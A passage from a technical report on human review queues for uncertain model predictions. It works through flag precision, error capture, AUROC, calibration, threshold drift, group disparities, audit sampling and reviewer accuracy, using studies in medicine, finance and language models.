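| Flags | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 60 |
| False alarms | 1,700 | 1,940 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 40 |
| Flag precision | 15% | 3% |

The better model leaves fewer missed errors, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms because it makes fewer errors overall. Its uncertainty score is no worse, since a flagged answer is three times as likely to be wrong as an average answer in both columns. Even a perfect score that put all 100 errors in the 2,000-place queue would have a precision of only 5%.

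This happens because the review rate stays at 20%. If the operator instead flags every case whose calibrated chance of error is above a fixed cutoff, a better model will usually produce fewer flags. If 60 of 400 flags were correct, precision would be back at 15%. An organization that switches to a more accurate model should therefore reconsider how many cases it reviews.

### Precision against capture

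Lowering the threshold adds flags, so error capture can only rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, because the model is more certain about the added cases.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured error capture at several review rates on questions about company filings. The questions ask for a number, such as a growth rate, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model got 30.1% of them wrong. The uncertainty score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The identity above turns Wang's capture figures into approximate precision:

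| Review rate | Error capture | Flag precision | Precision among the last 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 81% | 81% |
| 20% | 45% | 68% | 54% |
| 30% | 58% | 58% | 39% |

The last column is the one to use when deciding whether to enlarge the queue. Of the cases added by going from 20% to 30%, 39% are wrong, although the average for the whole queue is still 58%.

A better score improves both precision and capture at the same review rate. When Wang instead ranked answers by asking the model whether each one was true, precision was about 66% at a 10% review rate and 50% at 30%.

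### The limit on precision

The precision of flags on a calibrated two-class model's answers cannot exceed 50%, because the model always picks a class with a probability of at least 0.5. Among answers with the same probability, at most half are therefore wrong, and the same is true of any set of answers that a threshold selects.

This argument holds only if the model is calibrated for both classes. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) proves that with two classes, calibration for one implies calibration for the other. If "yes" is correct in 30% of the cases where the model gives it a 30% probability, then "no" is correct in the other 70%, which matches the probability the model gave "no".

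With K classes, the largest probability is at least 1/K, so expected precision is at most 1 − 1/K. The limit is 67% for three classes, 75% for four and 99% for a hundred. It applies to expected precision, so a small batch of flags can exceed it by luck.

Precision reaches the limit only if the model assigns every class the same probability in every flagged case. Normally it is lower, because a calibrated model's expected precision is the average chance of error across its flags. With two classes, an entropy threshold of 0.47 bits flags every answer with a 10% to 50% chance of being wrong. If the flagged cases are spread evenly over that range, precision is about 30%. If most are near the cutoff, it is closer to 10%.

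The limit applies only to flags based on the model's own probabilities. A flag that uses other information, such as distance from the training data, could select a group in which a two-class model is wrong more than half the time. But the operator could then improve the answers for that group by reversing them, without any review. Wang's 81% doesn't conflict with the proof, because a wrong numeric prediction has no single opposite to switch to.

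### What miscalibration changes

If a model is overconfident, its flagged answers are wrong more often than its probabilities imply, so precision is higher than expected and can exceed the limit. Underconfidence has the opposite effect.

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) describes a model that classifies gene-therapy virus particles as empty, containing single-stranded DNA or containing double-stranded DNA. Even after recalibration, the model was overconfident when its top probability was between 0.5 and 0.6. Its average confidence in that range was 55%, but only 46% of its answers were right. A flag there was therefore right 54% of the time, more than the 45% its probabilities implied.

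Recalibration doesn't necessarily change which cases are flagged, so it may do little to improve precision at a fixed review rate. Das and colleagues compared the original probabilities with four recalibrated versions, each flagging about 107 of 310 samples. In each version, 34 to 38 of the flagged samples were errors. The most accurate version caught the fewest errors because it made only 48, compared with 50 to 52 for the others.

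With the paper's own recalibration method, the model made 51 errors. The threshold flagged 107 samples, of which 37 were errors, a precision of 35%. The other 14 errors were among the 203 unflagged samples, so the error capture was 73%. Entropy ranked the errors about as well as the paper's own geometric score.

### Brain scans

Studies often publish accuracy before and after deferral instead of precision and capture. That is enough to calculate both, if the review rate is known. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the exact relation:

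error rate among unflagged cases = error rate × (1 − error capture) ÷ (1 − review rate)

For the model with 5% errors, this is 5% × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%.

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two kinds of neural network to sort brain MRI images into three tumor types and "no tumor". The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction over 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes. Sharma then set aside the 5% of test images with the highest entropy. The figures are averages over five training runs, scaled to 1,000 images:

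| | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 96.15% | 96.42% |
| Accuracy on unflagged images | 97.97% | 98.01% |
| Errors among all 1,000 images | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| Errors among the 950 unflagged images | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Correct flags among the 50 flagged images | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| Flag precision | 38% | 34% |
| Error capture | 50% | 47% |

Precision is high for such an accurate model because the queue is short. Flagging 50 images at random would have found about two errors. A longer queue would have had lower precision. At a 20% review rate, precision could not exceed about 19% even if the score ranked every error first.

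The networks were somewhat underconfident, and their accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than their confidence. A hospital that used the networks' probabilities to estimate the share of flagged cases that were errors would probably have overestimated it.

An earlier version of the project had an accuracy of 98.9%, but near-identical copies of some images were in both the training and test sets. Anyone planning a review queue from that figure would have expected at most 11 correct flags among 50. Sharma fixed the problem by keeping similar images together when splitting the data. But the source has no patient identifiers, so different images of the same patient could still be in both sets. That could make the entropy score look better than it would on new patients.

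Sharma also chose the most uncertain 5% by ranking all the test images. A hospital would have to set the threshold before seeing its images, so its review rate could differ from 5%. No radiologists took part, so the study measures how well entropy finds errors but not whether they would correct them.

### Breast ultrasound

In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) used images from Brazil's National Cancer Institute. The main analysis covers two images from each of 811 patients, 265 with malignant findings and 546 with benign ones. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored each image for malignancy, and the average of a patient's two scores determined the answer. The answer was right for 88.4% of patients and wrong for the other 94.

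The researchers ranked patients by how far their average score was from 0.5 and deferred those closest to it. With two classes, ranking by entropy gives the same order.

| | 80 patients deferred | 160 patients deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the patients kept | 67 of 731 | 43 of 651 |
| Correct flags | 27 | 51 |
| Flag precision | 34% | 32% |
| Error capture | 29% | 54% |

Doubling the queue barely lowered precision, because the second group of 80 patients contained 24 errors, compared with 27 in the first. A clinic with good reason to review the first 80 would have nearly as good a reason to review the next 80. The samples are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for precision in the first group runs from about 24% to 45%.

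The study tested whether disagreement between the two images could improve the flags. If one image looks malignant and the other benign, averaging their scores might hide a problem. Adding the difference between the scores changed very little. The patients kept still included 67 errors at about 90% coverage, and 42 instead of 43 at about 80%. The main outcome, the share of all patients with a missed error averaged over every level of coverage, fell from 2.995% to 2.984%, and the confidence interval for the change included zero.

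One reason is that the average limits how far apart the scores can be. If two scores between 0 and 1 average 0.9, they can differ by at most 0.2, as with 0.8 and 1. Large disagreements are possible only when the average is near 0.5, and those patients are already likely to get a flag. Nazarov and colleagues leave open whether a more flexible model or a measure of image quality would help.

They also tested a cutoff set in advance on other patients and intended to keep 90% of cases. It kept 735 of the 811 patients and deferred 76, of whom 44 (57.9%) had cancer, compared with 32.7% of the whole cohort. The flag was linked to cancer here, as in the Danish lung screening data but not in the Dutch mammography study. This may be because the model was less certain about malignant findings. The model made 64 errors among the patients kept, 46 of which were cancers it had classified as benign.

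All the patients came from one institution and had a biopsy, so the error rate and the share of cancers could be very different in a screening program.

### Other sectors

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The tuned version caught 96.3% of the errors, but it decided only 14% of the cases alone. It was right on 96.8% of those.

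Out of 1,000 cases, 860 were flagged for review. The other 140 contained about 4.5 errors. If those were the 3.7% of errors that escaped review, there were roughly 121 errors in total, and about 117 of them were in the reviewed cases. That puts flag precision at about 14%.

The system caught so many of the errors mostly because it sent 86% of cases to review, and reviewing that many at random would catch 86% of the errors. It still did better than random selection, since 3.2% of the answers it cleared were wrong, compared with about 12% overall. An untuned version sent 71% of cases to review and caught 72% of the errors, which is hardly better than choosing cases at random.

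In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a model that classifies orthopedic case descriptions was right 71.5% of the time. A verification step flagged 27.7% of cases, and accuracy on the rest was 84.4%. Per 1,000 cases, the model made 285 errors, 113 of them in the 723 unflagged cases, so it was wrong on 172 of the 277 flagged cases.

The last column below is flag precision divided by the error rate. It shows how many times more likely a flagged answer was to be wrong than an average one.

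| Study and task | Error rate | Review rate | Flag precision | Error capture | Precision ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, brain scans (vision transformer) | 3.9% | 5% | 38% | 50% | 10 |
| Nazarov and colleagues, breast ultrasound | 11.6% | 9.9% | 34% | 29% | 2.9 |
| Saka, court cases | about 12% | 86% | about 14% | 96% | 1.1 |
| Das and colleagues, virus particles | 16.5% | 34.5% | 35% | 73% | 2.1 |
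| *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, case descriptions | 28.5% | 27.7% | 62% | 60% | 2.2 |
| Wang, financial questions | 30.1% | 20% | 68% | 45% | 2.2 |

Most flags were correct only in the two studies with the highest error rates, so it is risky to apply one system's precision figure to another. The last column compares the scores more fairly, but it also depends on the review rate. At a review rate of 86%, its value cannot exceed 1.16, however good the score is.

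### Is a false alarm wasted work?

Saka counts reviews of correct answers in a "wasted-review rate". This is a reasonable measure of workload, but nobody knows beforehand which flags are false. Whether the queue as a whole is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be.

Suppose, as in the example for Chow's rule, that an error costs 20 times as much as a review and the reviewers are always right. In the example with 5% errors, 2,000 reviews prevent 300 errors that would have cost as much as 6,000 reviews. The queue is well worth it, although 85% of the flags are false alarms. With 1% errors, the same 2,000 reviews prevent errors that would have cost only as much as 1,200 reviews, so the queue costs more than it saves. The break-even precision is 1 in 20, or 5%. A queue with precision above 5% overall may still include cases whose chance of error is too low to justify a review.

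A review can be useful even when it confirms the model's answer. If a model gives a tumor a 55% chance of being benign and it is benign, the flag counts as a false alarm, but the model was close to guessing. A radiologist's confirmation gives the patient a much better basis for a decision. The ultrasound study's queue of 76 probably included some patients with cancer whose findings the model had correctly called malignant, but with little confidence. Those flags also count as false alarms, though few doctors would regret reviewing the images.

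*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on checking data collected from research papers, treats confirming a flagged value as a normal outcome. A reviewer may accept an unusual value because, for example, the experimental conditions really were different. The system keeps the reviewer's decisions as labels and uses them to improve its rules. Each check takes seconds if the reviewer can see the original page and table cell, so a false alarm there is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary house appraisal.

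False alarms can also do harm, because a reviewer may change a right answer to a wrong one. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used language models to find symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes. As an experiment, they flagged 571 "no" answers with high entropy. Only 53 of these were wrong, a precision of 9.3%. About 6% of all the system's "no" answers were wrong, so a flagged answer was about one and a half times as likely to be wrong as the average "no". A second look at the flagged notes corrected 5 of the 53 errors but turned 35 right answers into false positives.

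Hooman and colleagues conclude that high entropy indicated that a note was hard to interpret, whether or not the model had misread it. In some notes, the patient reported a symptom early in the visit and a later passage described it as resolved. Such notes are difficult for any reader, which may be why the second look did more harm than good.

Low precision makes this danger worse. Suppose reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see and spoil 5% of the right answers:

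| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 270 of 300 | 54 of 60 |
| Right answers spoiled | 85 of 1,700 | 97 of 1,940 |
| Net change in right answers | +185 | −43 |

The same reviewers improve the results of the worse model and worsen those of the better one. This assumes they review both queues with equal care, but a long run of false alarms may make them less careful.

Reviewing a correctly flagged case can also be wasted work if the reviewer can't fix the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on whether an intervention can help, the error's impact and the cost of the review, as well as the chance of error. For example, a model may well misread a blurred scan, but if the radiologist can't read it either, the patient needs a new scan and the review only delays it.

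### What AUROC leaves out

As noted earlier, the AUROC for error detection does not depend on how common errors are. The score that Das and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.80. At their threshold, it flagged 72.5% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. If those two percentages stayed the same while the model improved, precision would fall sharply:

| Error rate | Correct flags per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Flag precision |
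|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 1,196 | 2,255 | 35% |
| 5% | 363 | 2,565 | 12% |
| 1% | 73 | 2,673 | 3% |

An AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with every row. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violence. With an AUROC of about 0.70, a "high-risk" label is right about 70% of the time if half the people assessed later commit violence, but only about 10% of the time if 3% do.

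AUROC also averages over thresholds. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, it determines the average error capture over all review rates from 0 to 100%:

average error capture = error rate ÷ 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

With a 5% error rate and an AUROC of 0.80, the share of errors caught, averaged over all review rates, is 78.5%. This average gives a review rate of 80% as much weight as a review rate of 5%, but few organizations could review 80% of their cases.

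In one study, language models judged their own answers to math problems. The researchers compared two ways of flagging errors, the probability of a "yes, correct" verdict and a probe trained on the model's internal state. For one model and problem set, they could not establish a difference in AUROC, but when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across all six combinations of model and problem set, the probe's advantage at that review rate ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points.

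*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for factual errors in reviewers' comments on research papers. In the language-processing part of its data, 4.8% of comments contained one. Its method and a large language model that read the whole paper had almost the same AUROC there, 0.630 and 0.632. An operator who flagged the most suspicious 5% of comments could not tell from these figures how many flags would be right. With an AUROC of 0.63, errors could be three times as common among those comments as in the whole set, for a precision of about 14%, or no more common, for a precision of about 5%.

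Each model makes its own errors, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that this can bias comparisons of AUROC between models. It also warns that precision-based summaries can reward errors that are easy to detect. A developer could raise a model's error-detection score by making it fail on obviously strange inputs, even though this would make the model worse.

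The measure in the ultrasound study, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), avoids part of this problem because it improves with the model's accuracy as well as with its AUROC, but it still averages over every level of coverage. To estimate how many false alarms reviewers will see, an operator needs the error rate, review rate and error capture at the threshold in use.

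## Errors that pass without a flag

Lowering the threshold finds missed errors at a better rate than random review only if those errors tend to score higher than the correct answers that also went unflagged. In the example with 1,000 cases, the threshold flags 200 and leaves 20 errors among the other 800. Suppose those 20 errors score about the same as the 780 correct answers. Flagging another 200 cases would then catch about 5 of them, and 97.5% of the new flags would be false alarms, compared with 85% of the first 200. To catch half of the missed errors, reviewers would have to read about 400 of the 800 unflagged cases.

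Wrong answers get low uncertainty scores mainly because the model is overconfident, the input is unlike its training data, or the model has learned something false.

### Overconfidence

An overconfident model's entropy is too low. If the overconfidence is uniform across cases, lowering the threshold corrects for it. For example, suppose a two-class model's raw scores are twice as far apart as they should be. An answer that should get 80% gets 94%, and its entropy drops from 0.72 to 0.32 bits. A threshold of 0.47 bits no longer flags it, but a threshold of 0.095 bits flags exactly the cases that 0.47 would have flagged with correct probabilities.

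Uneven overconfidence is harder to fix. If the model assigns 99% probability to hundreds of right answers and also to a few wrong ones, they all have an entropy of 0.08 bits and no threshold separates them. Interval width has the same problem. If every range is half as wide as it should be, a lender can halve the cutoff, but that won't flag a few narrow ranges centered on the wrong price.

*VX-One* (2026) describes a system for sorting network attacks. On one dataset, a confidence cutoff of 0.5 left 37.5% of cases undecided and gave a false attribution rate of 55%. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 lowered that rate to 0.66% but left 97.3% of cases undecided. On another dataset, the model's confidence scores were so high that a fixed cutoff flagged almost nothing. The paper's remedy for such a model is to recalibrate it on new data.

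### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, even when the input resembles none of them. Ordinary training doesn't make it spread that probability evenly for such inputs, so entropy may stay low.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on four sets of satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Nearly all the networks became overconfident. Deferring the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as the images got worse.

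When 66% of answers are wrong, deferring a tenth of the images can raise accuracy on the rest from 34% to only 38%, even with a perfect uncertainty score. But the score also got worse at ranking errors, on a measure that covers every review rate. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help with cloudy ones. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

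Networks pretrained on satellite images produced nearly the same internal features for a clean image and a degraded one. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this similarity kept the confidence of the classifier using those features from falling much. The evidence is correlational, and one network with very stable features was the least overconfident.

A study of eye screening shows how completely a useful score can fail. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained a classifier to find diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist. On 366 photographs from the same dataset, the model missed three cases, and deferring the 20% of photographs with the highest entropy caught all three. Mardhani then applied the model to 1,878 photographs from another dataset without retraining:

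| | All photographs | After deferring 20% | Caught by the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 616 | 519 | 16% |
| False positives | 137 | 59 | 57% |
| All errors | 753 | 578 | 23% |

Random selection would have caught about 20% of each. The entropy score ranked missed disease worse than chance. The threshold did not cause this, because Mardhani set the review rate on the new photographs. A classifier trained on the second dataset did better, and deferring 20% reduced its missed cases from 129 to 72. This is a small study with one outside dataset, but the Columbia River model also had high confidence on many days when its predictions for unfamiliar rivers were wrong.

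Interval width can fail in the same way. Suppose house prices in a city fall by 15% after a lender trains its valuation model. The widths stay the same because the descriptions of the houses have not changed. Among valuations with a forecast standard deviation of 10%, the share within 10% of the sale price drops from 68% to about 30%, but no additional house gets a flag.

### False labels and false facts

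Random labeling mistakes tend to raise entropy. If 10% of the labels for one kind of scan are wrong at random, a well-calibrated two-class model gives the correct label about 90% probability on those scans, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. Systematic mistakes tend to lower entropy. If every record of a rare lesion carries the same wrong label, the model learns that label and gives it nearly all the probability. Likewise, if sale records in one district always include the price of a separate garage, a valuation model can learn a narrow range around the wrong price.

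Held-out cases usually come from the same records, so these answers score as correct in testing. The errors are then missing from the calibration check, the estimate of error capture and the data used to set the threshold.

Language models have a similar problem with false statements. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared each model's standard answer with 15 further samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They then measured how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from right answers. The figures are AUROCs:

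| Model | Science, self-consistent | Science, inconsistent | Trivia, self-consistent | Trivia, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low figures follow almost by definition, because semantic entropy is zero for these errors. Right answers can't score below zero, so any threshold that flags these errors also flags every right answer.

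Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors in these tests, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore find a smaller share of the errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues mentioned misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause, but did not test this.

A second model can help because models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained an error detector on the internal states of two models instead of one, and it ranked self-consistent errors better in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

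A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. When they asked the same questions in a different setting, for example as a child who wants help with a school project, the model got some wrong. With the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers, 10% to 40% of these errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The study excluded questions the model could not answer, so these percentages are not shares of all errors.

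For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the sets of confident errors in two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors, so the confident errors were not just noise. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B version, and *HACK* (2025) also found errors of this type in larger models. Simhi and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, tested open models from 2024, so the rates may differ for today's strongest models.

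### Does post-training harm calibration?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Most evidence indicates that post-training makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7% to the calibration error.

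The type of post-training probably affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the original Mistral 7B and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. The paper's explanation is that preference optimization, unlike the earlier training, does not use a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

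However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training on example answers also caused overconfidence, whichever dataset the developers used. The difference may be partly because it measured multiple-choice answers, while the Mistral comparison measured the meaning of free-form answers. Its remedy, label smoothing, sets the training target for the correct token slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over other tokens. This reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same for every combination of model and training data it tried.

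Benchmark scoring adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

When tuning worsens a model's calibration, a threshold fitted before tuning becomes unreliable, even if the score still ranks errors equally well. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the errors they studied in the original Mistral model had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Flagging answers with a probability below 0.8 would therefore catch many more of the original model's errors than of the tuned model's.

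### How a fixed threshold drifts

Operators often set a threshold once and keep it while the inputs change. The review rate may then rise, as it did from 10% to 27% when Peeters and colleagues applied their lung nodule cutoff at a hospital. The increase strains reviewers, but people notice it.

A higher review rate can also mean that the flags are working. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash either about 18 frames or only 6 from each video. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, which Ortiz takes as a sign that it does not detect missing evidence. But the median does not reflect a useful change among the less confident answers. With 6 frames and the same threshold, coverage fell from 64% to 54%, while the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%.

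The danger is that a score can fall while errors rise. Lee (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, using supply-chain records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were trained on business orders from before February 2020 to predict eight details of each order. Lee used orders from February to July 2020 to build conformal sets that should contain the right class 90% of the time, then tested them on later orders.

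| Predicted detail | Sets containing the right class, February–July 2020 | After July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% |
| Shipping conditions | 94% | 22% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

On the tasks that failed worst, entropy fell and the sets got smaller. In the later period, the sets for payment terms missed the correct answer 86% of the time. Since a set always includes the model's first choice, at least 86% of those first choices were wrong. Lee did not simulate human review, but a fixed cutoff on entropy or set size would probably have sent fewer of these orders to a person.

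The failing models tended to depend heavily on one input. For shipping conditions, that input was the order's document number, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. The models were collections of decision trees. A decision tree sends an unseen number down one of its existing branches, so the prediction can be as confident as it would be for a familiar number.

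Standard tests for changed inputs raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the unaffected one, so they didn't show which models to fix. Quarterly retraining raised the share for shipping conditions by 19 percentage points in a single run, but barely helped another failing task.

Sometimes only the frequency of the classes changes. If a disease becomes twice as common but each case looks the same as before, the model is no less confident about any single scan. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), every detector based on confidence or internal features missed such changes. A simple statistical test of how often the model gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of them, without human labels.

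Moving a threshold between tasks also has mixed results. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a 75% confidence cutoff calibrated on the TriviaQA questions scored worse on another question set, PopQA, than answering nothing. The threshold moved from PopQA to TriviaQA was cautious. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds moved from one set of long factual answers to another kept error rates roughly at their targets.

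### Uneven effects on groups

Even without drift, a threshold can work well on average and badly for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Deferring uncertain cases raised average accuracy on the remaining cases in all five. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 points. On photographs labeled by hair color, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model deferred more cases.

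One dataset contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues explain the widening gap with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. The operator defers cases with margins near zero. Suppose three groups have bell-shaped margins with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 0.1 and −0.5, and the operator defers every case with confidence below 1:

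| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on unflagged cases | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| B | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| C | 31% | 18% | 62% |

Group B gets more reviews than group A but benefits less, because the model makes many of its errors on group B with high confidence. In group C, most of the confident answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margins of a suitable shape, a group's accuracy before deferral determines whether it gains or loses from deferral.

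To fix this, they trained the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. The groups then had similar accuracy before deferral, and deferral improved accuracy for all of them. This method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new ones.

Separate thresholds are another option, but later work suggests they are unreliable when the data change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied classes instead of groups of people and found that the weakest class lost the most when the data changed. On one set of images, giving each class its own threshold, fitted on the old data, helped the weakest class but hurt other weak classes and made the prediction sets much larger. Labels from the new setting helped, but protecting every class with high confidence required many of them.

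### Auditing the unflagged cases

A review system does not detect the errors it fails to flag, because only flagged cases get a human label. If the number of missed errors in the 1,000-case example rose from 20 to 60, the reviewers would still see 200 cases and 30 errors. In Mardhani's transfer test, 519 cases of disease went unflagged, but someone looking only at the queue might have concluded that the flags worked well, because 47% of the flagged photographs were errors. Retraining on reviewers' labels would not necessarily help, since those labels come from cases where the model's uncertainty was already high.

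The remedy is to have people review a random sample of unflagged cases as well. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among unflagged cases is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. In general, the limit after n cases with no errors is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
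|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The audit sample has to be random, because auditing only the unflagged cases with the highest entropy would miss the confident errors. Even if an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%, so 100,000 unflagged cases could still include about 1,000 errors. If only 30 of the 300 cases come from a particular group, the limit for that group is 9.5%.

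These limits assume that the operator fixed the audit's size in advance. If the operator checks the limit after every case and stops when it looks good, the limit will be too optimistic. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases that stays valid however often the operator checks it. An audit that includes flagged cases can also show whether the score still separates errors from correct predictions. Maganti recommends measuring the score's AUROC on a small labeled sample and flagging whole images instead of pixels when the AUROC drops below about 0.70.

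Audits are slow to reveal small changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated a 2.5% change in the correct answers without changing the inputs. After 2,000 checks, its monitor had detected the change only 11.3% of the time.

Rare errors are even harder to find by audit. About 9.8 in 1,000 unflagged exams in the Dutch mammography data involved a cancer, so a random audit of 300 would include about three. If a model called all of those unflagged exams normal, its error rate would be only about 1%, and the audit would find no errors about 5% of the time. To learn what share of cancers goes unflagged, a screening program needs a much larger audit, or it must follow the unflagged women and count the cancers that doctors find later.

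## What reviewers add on flagged cases

Reviewers can miss errors and change right answers to wrong ones, so deferral improves accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive.

### The break-even condition

Unflagged cases keep the model's answers, so deferral cannot change how many of them are right. On flagged cases, the reviewer's answer replaces the model's. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

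review rate × (reviewers' accuracy on flagged cases − model's accuracy on flagged cases)

Review improves accuracy on flagged cases only if reviewers are right more often than the model on those cases. The model's accuracy there is one minus flag precision, so reviewers must be right more than 85% of the time on a queue with 15% precision, and more than 97% of the time on one with 3% precision. The reviewers in the earlier example, who corrected 90% of errors and spoiled 5% of right answers, were right on about 94% of the first queue and 95% of the second, so they improved the worse model's results but not the better model's.

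Yu and colleagues prove this condition and test it with simulated reviewers on the Columbia River data. On the days their error estimator flagged, the model was right about 93% of the time. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, but reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Reviewers had to be very accurate to help because, at that study's costs, many "no" answers go to review even when the chance of error is small. For the same reason, a review that lowers accuracy can still save money. Even reviewers who were right only 70% of the time cut the daily cost by about a quarter, although adjusting the model's cutoff saved far more without reviews.

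The condition also applies to each part of a queue. In Wang's tests on company filings, to help, a reviewer needed to be right on 19% of the most uncertain tenth of answers but on 61% of the third most uncertain tenth. Reviewers can be more accurate than the model across a whole queue and still be less accurate on the cases nearest the threshold.

### Cases that are hard for people too

Organizations usually know how accurate their reviewers are overall, but that accuracy may not hold for flagged cases, which are not typical. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used images from camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time about whether an image contained an animal, and the model was right 97.2% of the time. The researchers' rule deferred about 1% of the images to people.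 When 198 online participants looked at a sample of the deferred images without any information from the model, they were right 58.4% of the time, not far above guessing.

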